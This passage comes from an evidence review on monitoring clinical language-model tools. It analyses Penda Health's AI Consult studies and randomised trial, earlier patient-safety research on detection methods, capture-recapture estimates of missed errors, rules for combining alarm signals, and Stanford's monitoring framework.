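Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025 and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups until 18 April. They report a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, so two digits were probably swapped. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. All but one of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

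The 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated 5,666 randomly selected visits from the records. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, then graded visits with the same form. The table shows how much less often errors occurred in the AI group from 1 March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

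| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% fewer | 46.5% fewer | 46.4% fewer |
| Tests | 10.3% fewer | 9.9% fewer | 13.7% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% fewer | 19.4% fewer | 16.4% fewer |
| Treatment | 12.7% fewer | 21.5% fewer | 19.1% fewer |

By the physicians' count, one visit in 14 avoided a treatment error because of the tool. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that they found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it, both very high rates. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that the high starting rates and the non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported gains.

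The physicians also disagreed a lot about what counted as an error. On 1,387 visits that two physicians each rated, kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.22 to 0.29. This disagreement is unlikely to have created a false difference between the groups, because the raters didn't know which group a visit came from. Random mistakes in rating would normally make a real difference look smaller. But if physicians can't agree on which visits contain an error, it is hard to say how much a 13% reduction in errors helps patients.

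The two LLM judges agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. On whether the history contained an error, kappa was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3, compared with 0.26 between physicians. Hospitals still have reason to be cautious about relying on the judges' larger estimates, because clinicians in the AI group had spent weeks revising their notes until GPT-4o no longer flagged them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that other OpenAI models may rate such notes more highly for the same reasons.

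### Alerts left in red

In the opening weeks, clinicians mostly carried on as before. Both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and started a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Colleagues who used the tool well coached the others, and each clinician received a personal left-in-red rate with a ranking against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other.

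The campaign seems to have made a large difference. During the first month, the AI group had only 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the other group, which could have been due to chance. Clinicians also appeared to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first check of at least one section was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, with no such fall in the other group.

The colours matched the physicians' ratings for most kinds of error.

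| Last colour for that section | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

For tests, the colour gave Penda no information. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended green, so a low left-in-red rate doesn't mean care was good.

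The rate has other weaknesses as a monitoring tool. Clinicians can sometimes clear an alert by adding a sentence to the note without changing the treatment, and they push the rate up when they rightly overrule a bad alert. One clinician complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the note recorded that the patient was vomiting and could keep no medicine down. The rate also depends on the model that sets the colours, so if an update made GPT-4o more lenient, the rate would fall even if care stayed the same. Shadow mode would show this, because the rate would also fall for clinicians without access.

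### What patients and staff reported

Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 38.5% of them in each group. Of those reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, and answers from the majority who were not reached could have changed it in either direction.

Patients who had received medication the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients go elsewhere when they don't get medicine they think they need, whether or not they need it. If so, monitoring how many patients seek care elsewhere could make a model that reduces unnecessary antibiotic prescribing look worse than one that increases it.

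Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. There was one death in each group.

- A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool. In shadow mode, AI Consult had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.
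- An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician in the AI group. The tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the study, when red alerts did not display reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

In three other reports from the AI group, the tool failed to prevent an error, including one in which a patient received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new danger. Twelve reports are far too few to compare the groups, and they include only events that someone noticed and reported. The first death also shows the ethical problem with shadow mode, because the software had recorded a warning that might have saved the patient.

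### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, a mostly different research team began a trial at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

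The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Callers who didn't know the patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14 and tried again every day if nobody answered. They lost track of only 90 patients, a large improvement on the earlier calls. Two physicians from a panel of six then judged each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

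| Result | With AI | Without AI | Odds ratio after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| High patient satisfaction | Median 4 out of 5 | Median 4 out of 5 | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Better-rated diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
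| Better-rated treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The last two rows come from a review of 2,000 records. If, for example, 60% of records without AI had an appropriate treatment plan, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 72% of records with AI had one.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It did not review green results in the same way, so the 4.2% does not measure how often the tool approved a dangerous plan.

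The satisfaction result covers 826 patients, none of whom saw the tool. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and 95% of patients thought the length was right. Because patients had nothing different to notice, the survey was unlikely to detect any effect.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

News coverage of the trial can seem contradictory because the reports use different measures. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* uses the raw counts and gives failure rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, while NPR (2026) uses the adjusted odds ratio and reports a 23% decrease in failures. Both say the difference was not statistically significant.

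Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but their patient table suggests a cause. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse.

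| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate with AI is a quarter lower in each clinic but higher overall, because most of the patients treated with AI went to the clinic where failures are common. Adjustment largely removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. The trial's analysis also allowed for differences between individual clinicians, some of whom may have had an unusually high number of failures.

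The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Four explanations for the gap

Reviewers saw a clear improvement in diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial could not confirm that patients did better. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* concludes that the process improved but the outcome did not. That is a little too strong, because the interval is also consistent with a fairly large benefit. There are four plausible explanations for the gap between the reviewers' findings and the patient outcomes, and more than one may be true.

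Some of the measured improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because reviewers in both Kenyan studies judged care from the record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the first study, notes in the AI group had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The largest improvement was in the recorded history. A fuller note can also make the same treatment look better justified.

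The trial offers a partial check, because the researchers also looked at specific decisions. Antibiotic use was correct for 42% of feverish patients in the AI group and 46% in the group without AI. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% in the AI group started treatment, compared with 24% in the other group. The groups were small and chance could explain both differences, but neither result suggests that treatment clearly improved. There was a real drop in antibiotic costs, which were about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, nearly four times the 4 cents that the model cost to run.

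In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan, received feedback on it from a language model, and could then revise it. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, then compared the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Other physicians judged a subset of the plans from the notes alone.

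Abaluck and colleagues report that the physicians who had only the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans. Those who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, even though the health workers had changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The model's feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases found. The study shows that a blinded review of records can find an improvement that doctors who examine the patients do not see. It doesn't prove that Penda's gains existed only in the records, because the Nigerian tool and clinics were different.

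The model may produce real gains that are too small or too slow to show. Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly, Alastair Denniston, who co-authored the trial, told the University of Birmingham. The first study's figures fit this explanation, since physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients reached were not feeling better on day 8.

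The two results may be compatible. The first study implies about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits, and the trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Both could be right if about one in 14 avoided errors prevents a failure within two weeks. Some benefits would also take more than two weeks to appear. In one of OpenAI's examples, the tool flagged signs of anaemia in a patient treated for tonsillitis. Treating the anaemia could greatly benefit the patient over the following months without affecting whether the sore throat was gone in 14 days.

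The trial had too few patients because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Nothing in the first study had suggested an effect that large on errors in diagnosis or treatment, let alone on patients' health. They partly blame the trial's imprecision on a lower event rate than they expected, but the rate without AI was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed.

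If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, the rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%. Detecting this would take about 42,600 patients per group, using the formula from the previous section. The total for both groups rises to about 128,000 after allowing for the similarity between patients of the same clinician, as the trial's own plan did. This is close to the 139,000 that co-author Bilal Mateen gave NPR. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions, the researchers estimated they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference, and they decided not to extend the trial.

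The lower end of the trial's interval is 0.55, so a halving of failures is unlikely. The data are consistent with either a reduction of a third or no reduction.

Of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, clinicians followed 195 fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. The trial added no incentives for using the tool. The first study found the clearest benefits only after Penda's coaching began, so more coaching might have produced a larger effect in the trial.

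Ignored alerts can explain why the benefit was small, but not why the records improved more clearly than the outcomes, since a clinician who ignores an alert improves neither. The control clinicians may also have learned from the tool, which can explain a small benefit but not that gap. The trial started so soon after the first study that some of them may already have used AI Consult for weeks, and a configuration error gave some of them access for a time during the trial.

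The only certain explanation is that the trial had too few patients to distinguish a small benefit from none. The Nigerian results also give good reason to suspect that record reviews overstate the benefit. Penda could check this by copying the Nigerian design, with a second clinician examining a random sample of patients. That would require far fewer patients than another trial of treatment failure.

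### What each result would have told a manager

A manager with only one of these results could have reached almost any decision.

| Evidence | Result | Likely conclusion from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | Median of 4 out of 5 in both groups | The tool makes no difference, so drop it |
| Calls on day 8 | 3.8% not better with AI, 4.3% without | It may help slightly |
| Staff safety reports | 12 reports, none blaming the tool's advice | It is safe |
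| Review of records | 13% fewer treatment errors | Give it to every clinician |
| Review of red alerts | 4.2% unsafe, 23% ignored | Make clinicians follow the alerts |
| Raw treatment failures | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without | It may be harming patients |
| Adjusted treatment failures | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | It is promising but unproven |

The conclusion about red alerts could do direct harm, because clinicians who obeyed every alert would also follow the unsafe ones. The earlier audit suggests that they already accept some bad advice. Dropping the tool because of the satisfaction survey would be nearly as hard to defend, since patients never saw the tool and couldn't judge it.

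All of these results also come from particular versions of GPT-4o. The first study used the August 2024 version, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), and the trial used the May 2025 release. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and be safer. A better model might give fewer unsafe alerts, but clinicians could still ignore the good ones, and showing that patients recover more often would still take a very large trial.

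## How far the signals overlap and how to combine them

At Penda, record reviewers saw a clear improvement that patients did not notice and the trial could not confirm. Similar mismatches are likely at other hospitals. A second or third signal is more useful the more often it picks up errors that the first one misses, and the best evidence on how often this happens comes from patient safety research that predates language models.

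### What different methods found in the same patients

In 2008, Weissman, Schneider and colleagues compared interviews with medical records for 998 people who had been in Massachusetts hospitals in 2003. According to *Patients reveal adverse events in the hospital that are not documented in the medical records*, an official summary, 23% of the patients described at least one adverse event, meaning harm from their care rather than their illness. The records showed one for only 11%. Kappa, a measure of agreement between the two methods, was only 0.20, and 0.33 for serious events. The records contained 11 serious, preventable events, and the interviews revealed 21 more. In nine of those, the symptoms began after the patient went home. The interviews also had gaps, because they took place six to twelve months later and only with people well enough to talk.

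Most such reports seem to be genuine. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes a study of more than 2,000 discharged patients in which physicians agreed that over 70% of the events patients reported were real adverse events.

*Identifying medication misadventures* compared record review, patient interviews and reports from nurses and resident physicians across the same 133 admissions. Together they revealed 106 medication errors and drug injuries. About 80% of these came from only one source: 54 from the records, 12 from patients, 10 from the physicians and 9 from nurses. All five life-threatening injuries were in the records, but patients mentioned only one of them.

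Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of detecting adverse events among 795 patients at three US hospitals with strong safety programmes. Reviewers who searched the records for warning signs, such as an antidote or a suddenly stopped drug, found 354 events. A search of discharge codes found 35, and voluntary staff reports contained 4. These counts add up to the published total of 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the total counts some events more than once.

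The less common finds could still be serious. Eight of the 393 events were in the most severe category, death, and the discharge codes accounted for four of them. The institute that developed the trigger tool partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute, but other evidence also shows that staff report few events. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department, estimated that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of harm events among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Staff had not thought there was anything to report for another 61% of events, and the remaining 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not reported this time.

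A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), counted events captured by any kind of hospital surveillance, not just incident reports, and found that hospitals still missed half of the events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information. A hospital that puts a "report a problem" button beside its model's output should therefore expect few reports and tell staff what counts as a problem.

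Low overlap can mean that the methods detect different problems, rather than that one of them works badly. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, 2011) searched for 498 adverse events from Dutch hospital records in the same hospitals' complaints, legal claims and incident reports. They found 18, only one of which was in both a patient complaint and a staff report. Of the reviewed patients with any complaint, claim or incident report, fewer than 5% had one that matched an adverse event. Patients often wrote about the quality of care, and staff about departures from procedure, so the reports mostly concerned things that the record reviewers weren't looking for.

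Overlap can also be low because the methods examined different patients. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) reports 68 events found by five methods, with no event found by more than one method. But the record review covered a random 150 of 4,095 patients, so even a perfect review would be expected to include less than one of the 20 events that the doctors had reported. To measure overlap, a hospital has to apply the methods it is comparing to the same outputs.

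No comparable study of a clinical language model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. El Arab and colleagues' review left out preprints and did not systematically search hospitals' own reports, so a hospital may have done this work without publishing it in a journal. Penda's researchers used several methods but didn't count the errors that more than one method found. The older studies are therefore only a rough guide, especially since the recording behind a scribe's note gives auditors more information than an ordinary hospital chart does.

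### Which failures each signal would show

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not measured rates. They assume that auditors have the recording or chart and that the hospital runs its test cases at least monthly.

| Failure | Audit | Test case | Patient signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Likely, in weeks | Likely, at the next run | Likely if the patient reads it and knows the truth, in days to months | Unlikely |
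| Omission | Likely, in weeks | Likely, at the next run | Possible if the patient remembers saying it, in days to months | Unlikely |
| Wrong dose | Possible, in weeks, but a rare error may not be in the sample | Likely, at the next run | Possible if it differs from what the doctor said, in days | Possible, in weeks to months |
| Missed emergency | Unlikely, because it is rare | Likely, at the next run | Possible, in days, but often after harm | Likely for a single case with linked records, in weeks; a trend can take years |
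| Bias against a group | Possible with extra sampling, in months | Likely with matched variants, at the next run | Unlikely, because patients see only their own answers | Possible, in years |
| Silent update | Possible if the error rate changes a lot, in months | Likely, at the next run | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Clinicians ignoring good advice | Likely if auditors compare the advice with the final plan, in weeks | Impossible | Very unlikely | Possible, in years, with no clue to the cause |

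The test case column makes test cases look better than they are, because its entries hold only if somebody anticipated the failure and wrote a case for it.

A hospital that could use only two methods would do best with test cases and random audits, since at least one of them is likely to expose each failure in the table. It would still need to ask patients to find out about symptoms that begin at home, or a false history that the patient could correct but the recording doesn't contradict, because neither method would reveal these.

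### Estimating the errors nobody found

Overlap can also help a hospital estimate how many errors it has missed. Suppose auditors check every note from one month against its recording and find 60 errors. Patients who receive the same notes report 30 errors, 12 of which the auditors also found. The auditors therefore found 40% of the errors that patients reported. If they also found 40% of all errors, the total is 60 / 0.4 = 150.

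| | Patients reported it | Patients did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors found it | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Auditors missed it | 18 | 72 (estimated) | 90 |
| Total | 30 | 120 | 150 |

The two methods together found 78 errors, so an estimated 72 went unseen. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. In general,

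total = (found by the first method × found by the second) / found by both

The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. *Hepatitis A surveillance* provides a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, along with its confidence interval. Here that formula gives a total of 144 errors, with a range of about 93 to 196, so between about 15 and 118 errors could be unseen.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are real and that the hospital matches the two lists correctly. If 10 of the 18 errors that only patients reported turn out to be misunderstandings, the estimated total falls from 150 to 100. If auditors and patients describe the same error so differently that nobody recognises the match, the measured overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

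The hardest assumption to meet is independence, which means that an error patients report is no more likely than any other to be on the auditors' list. Some errors are simply easier for everyone to see. A false diagnosis of cancer will probably catch the attention of both a patient and an auditor, while both may overlook a missing detail about a cough. Suppose there are 50 conspicuous errors and 300 subtle ones:

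| | Errors | Auditors find | Patients report | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 (60%) | 18 (36%) | 10.8 |
| Subtle | 300 | 30 (10%) | 12 (4%) | 1.2 |
| Total | 350 | 60 | 30 | 12 |

The hospital sees the same three numbers as before (60, 30 and 12) and again estimates 150 errors. The true total is 350, with 272 unseen instead of 72. The estimate is too low because the auditors caught 40% of patient-reported errors, mostly conspicuous ones, but only 17% of all errors. Calculating separately for each kind of error would give the right answer in principle, but the overlap in the subtle group is only about one error, and finding two instead would halve that group's estimate.

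The French study *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) counted kidney injuries caused by drugs at one hospital over six months. A chart review found 445 cases, the national database of reported drug reactions had 36, and 27 were in both. From this overlap, the study estimated a total of 593. But 53% of the reported cases were in the most severe grade, compared with 18% of those found only in charts. If the chart reviewers also recognised severe cases more easily, the real total was higher than 593.

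Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If a doctor corrects a note after a patient complains and the auditor then reads only the corrected version, the auditor can't find that error, so the overlap is too small. Two sources alone can't show which kind of dependence is present. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore strongly recommends using at least three. An LLM judge could be the third source, but it would read the same transcripts as the auditors and might miss the same errors.

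Some errors may be impossible to detect with any of these methods. When a doctor accepts a model's wrong dose and passes it on, neither the patient nor an auditor who only compares the note with the recording sees a discrepancy. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies a related calculation to language models and states this limit explicitly. Its estimates cover what a particular way of sampling has not yet found, but exclude anything that no sampling could find.

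### Using a random audit to avoid the independence problem

A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the audited notes at random. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, proposed this for disease testing in places such as retirement homes. Residents who feel ill volunteer for tests, so the volunteers are unrepresentative. Staff then test a small random sample, drawn after volunteering closes so that neither group affects the other. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, extended the method to cases where the first source records only positives. Patient complaints are such a source, because patients rarely report that a note is correct.

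Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes and patients have reported 120 confirmed errors, each in a different note. Auditors check a random 500 notes without knowing which ones patients have complained about. They find errors in 25, of which patients had already reported 6. The other 19 are among the 494 sampled notes that have no confirmed patient report. Since 9,880 notes have no such report, the estimated number of notes with errors is

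120 + 19 × (9,880 / 494) = 500

The audit alone would also give an estimate of 500 errors (5% of 10,000), with a 95% interval of about ±186. Adding the patient reports narrows this to about ±164. The gain is modest because patients reported only about a quarter of the errors.

This works no matter how unrepresentative the patients who complain are, but Doerfler and colleagues assume that the random check classifies every case correctly. Random sampling gives subtle errors a fair chance of being included, but it doesn't help auditors notice them. If auditors miss half the errors that patients haven't reported, the estimate will still be far too low. The hospital should therefore have two people review some of the sampled notes in depth, to measure how much an ordinary audit misses.

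### How many signals should have to agree

A hospital that watches several signals needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Suppose it checks three independent signals every quarter: patient reports, audits and outcomes. Each has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong and a 60% chance of detecting a real fault.

| Rule | False alarm in a quarter | Real fault detected |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, used alone | 5% | 60% |
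| Any one of three | 14% | 94% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 65% |
| All three | 0.01% | 22% |

For the second rule, the chance that none of the three signals raises an alarm is 0.95³ (86%) when nothing is wrong and 0.4³ (6%) when there is a fault. For the third, the chance of detecting a fault is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 65%. Requiring two signals to agree produces fewer false alarms and detects more faults than relying on one, but it still misses about a third of faults.

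The better rule depends on how common faults are and how much disruption a false alarm causes. If a new fault appears in one quarter out of 20, only about 26% of alarms under the any-one rule will be real, compared with 82% when two signals are required. A hospital could use both rules, making a quick check after the first alarm, such as rerunning the test cases, and investigating fully if a second signal also raises an alarm. A single confirmed error that could have killed someone should lead to an investigation without waiting for a second signal.

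These figures are too optimistic if the signals tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that all three miss the same 30% of faults and each detects 86% of the rest, so that each still detects 60% overall. The any-one rule then catches 70% of faults instead of 94%. The two-signal rule hardly changes, at 66%, so the any-one rule catches only four more faults in every hundred than the two-signal rule while raising many more false alarms. Adding a fourth signal that misses the same 30% would help very little, and a weaker signal that detects some of those faults would help more.

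A single cause can also trigger false alarms in several signals at once. A bad flu season might bring more admissions, more complaints about rushed visits and messier recordings for the auditors to check. If such a cause sets off all three alarms in 3% of quarters, and each signal still has a 5% false alarm rate overall, the two-signal rule gives a false alarm in 3.1% of quarters instead of 0.7%. Two signals that agree are therefore weaker evidence of a problem with the model when something outside it could have affected both.

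The signals can also lag a fault by different amounts of time. A fault that begins in March might show up in test cases in March, in patient reports in April and in admissions in June. A rule that requires two alarms in the same month would miss it. The hospital should sort reports and outcomes by the date of the visit and wait long enough for the slower signal to appear before concluding that the two conflict.

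A hospital that tracks all three signals separately for each combination of five clinics and four languages has 60 monitors, and at a 5% false alarm rate it should expect three false alarms every quarter. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, even when many monitors run continuously. Their test for lost accuracy also checks whether the drop exceeds a margin the hospital considers important, so a real but trivial change doesn't trigger an alarm.

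### Pooling rare errors across tasks

Some faults are too rare to stand out in any one task. Kellogg and colleagues propose combining error reports from tasks that rely on the same model and the same capability. In their example, a model loses information from long inputs. Staff occasionally report gaps in hospital-stay summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions, but the pattern becomes clear only when someone combines the reports. The hospital then shortens the inputs for all three tasks.

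Suppose each of three tasks normally produces four reports of missing information a month, and one month the counts are 7, 8 and 7. Chance alone would produce a count of seven or more in about 11% of months, and eight or more in about 5%, so no single count is alarming. But the total is 22 where the hospital expected 12, and chance alone would produce a total of 22 or more in only 0.6% of months.

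Pooling can also hide a fault. If reports about discharge instructions jump to 10 while the other tasks have 4 and 3, the total is 17, and chance would produce at least that many in about 10% of months. Chance would produce 10 or more reports about discharge instructions alone in only about 0.8% of months. If an update improves visit notes but damages discharge instructions, the changes can also cancel out in the pooled count. The hospital should therefore keep the separate counts and use the pooled one as an additional check.

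The pooled error rate can also change because the mix of tasks changes. If discharge instructions contain more errors than visit notes, a larger share of discharge instructions raises the pooled rate even if the model is no worse at either task. Comparing the observed number of errors with the number expected from each task's usual rate and current volume corrects for this. Severity needs separate attention because omitting a blood thinner from discharge instructions matters more than omitting a hobby from a visit note.

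Another risk is that the tasks may not share a capability. Writing a note from a conversation requires recognising speech and working out who said what, while summarising a chart requires neither. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks use several capabilities, that nobody has fully defined the categories, and that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They have not tested the proposal on real data. Until someone does, a pooled alarm is best treated as a reason to look for a common cause, such as long inputs. If the hospital finds one and changes all three tasks, it should rerun each task's test cases, since a fix that helps one task may harm another.

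### Investigating a disagreement

Suppose patients' reports of wrong medication in scribe notes rise from 10 to 20 a month after an update, while a monthly audit of 100 notes still finds serious errors in about 5%. The hospital produces 8,000 such notes a month. It could investigate in this order:

1. **Match the dates and versions.** Sort the reports and audited notes by the date of the visit and the version of the scribe. A complaint that arrives in May may concern a note from February.
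2. **Check whether the measurement changed.** If the patient portal began sending reminders in the same month, twice as many patients may be reading their notes. If a new doctor joined the audit, that doctor should rate some old notes again, mixed in with new ones, to show whether the standard has moved.
3. **Work out whether the quiet signal could have shown the fault.** Ten extra reports among 8,000 notes is a rise of about 0.1 percentage points. Even if patients report only one error in ten, the true error rate has risen by about 1.3 points, which an audit of 100 notes has little chance of detecting. The audit result doesn't contradict the patients at all.
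4. **Apply both methods to the same notes.** Give the auditors the 20 reported notes mixed with 20 others, without saying which are which. Then phone the patients whose notes contained errors in the ordinary audit, and ask whether the medication list is right.
5. **Try to reproduce the error.** Turn the confirmed errors into test cases and run each one repeatedly on the old and new versions, if the vendor still offers the old one.
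6. **Fix the gap in the monitoring as well as the fault.** Record which method missed the problem and why, and change the sample, question or test set accordingly.

Suppose the auditors confirm 14 of the 20 reports, and 11 of those 14 come from telephone visits. The usual audit had never included telephone visits because the hospital stored their recordings in a different system. The audit was accurate for the visits it covered, but it missed the problems that patients correctly reported in telephone visits. If the hospital had averaged the two results into one quality score, it would have seen a slight decline without learning that most of the confirmed reports came from telephone visits.

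The patients could still be right even if the auditors confirm none of their reports. A patient may have misspoken during the visit or know that an old medication list is wrong, and the recording would not show either. The hospital should check the pharmacy record or ask the patient before dismissing a report.

When audit results get worse but patients report nothing new, the hospital should first check whether patients could have recognised the errors. When test cases fail but audits look normal, the hospital can search its logs for real inputs that resemble the failed cases. It may find that such inputs are rare, or that clinicians have been correcting the drafts before the auditors see them.

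If records improve but outcomes don't, the hospital can ask, as at Penda, whether it had enough patients to detect a realistic benefit and whether a second clinician who examines the patients also sees better care. If outcomes get worse while audits look normal, reviewers trace each harmed patient's case back through the treatment, the clinician's decision and the model's output. This can show whether the model was wrong, the clinician ignored good advice, or the illness had nothing to do with either.

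## Who does the monitoring, what it costs and when a model is stopped

An investigation can take weeks, so a hospital may have to turn a model off before it knows what went wrong. Someone therefore has to watch each signal and have the authority to act on it.

### Stanford's framework

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford Health Care uses for both older predictive tools and language models. Each monitoring plan lists the metrics, when to review them, who is responsible for acting if they change, and what that person should do. The metrics fall into three groups, shown here with examples from ChatEHR, Stanford's tool for asking questions about patient records.

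| Group | What it covers | Examples from ChatEHR |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Whether the tool runs, and whether changes in other hospital software have broken it | Error counts, response times, fetching the same patients' records again to see whether the data still match |
| Performance | Whether the outputs stay accurate as care and data change | Clinicians' agreement with outputs, reruns of cases with known answers |
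| Impact | Whether clinicians and patients benefit | Share of flagged patients who get a referral |

In *Trust but verify*, a talk on this work, Keyes (2025) calls performance the hardest of the three to monitor, and the ChatEHR report by Shah and colleagues shows why.

Stanford has built seven automations on ChatEHR, each doing one fixed job. Clinicians agree on the right answers for a set of real records, and Stanford reruns that set whenever the underlying model changes. One automation flags patients who might suit hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the flags they gave feedback on, and 20% of the patients whose flags they confirmed were referred. If that feedback is typical, about 16 of every 100 flagged patients get a referral. These figures don't show how many suitable patients the automation missed.

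Another automation screens for infections after surgery. Its target agreement rate is only 10%, because Stanford designed it to catch as many infections as possible and accepts the false alarms. An agreement rate of 15% would be fine for this tool but far too low for the hospice one, so each tool needs its own threshold.

A third automation finds patients who could move to a less intensive unit. Stanford credits it with at least $2.4 million a year in extra revenue, but the report has no figure for how often clinicians agreed with it, because Stanford introduced the tool before consistently collecting that feedback. Sending a sick patient to the wrong unit could harm them, so the tool's mistakes deserve at least as much attention as its revenue.

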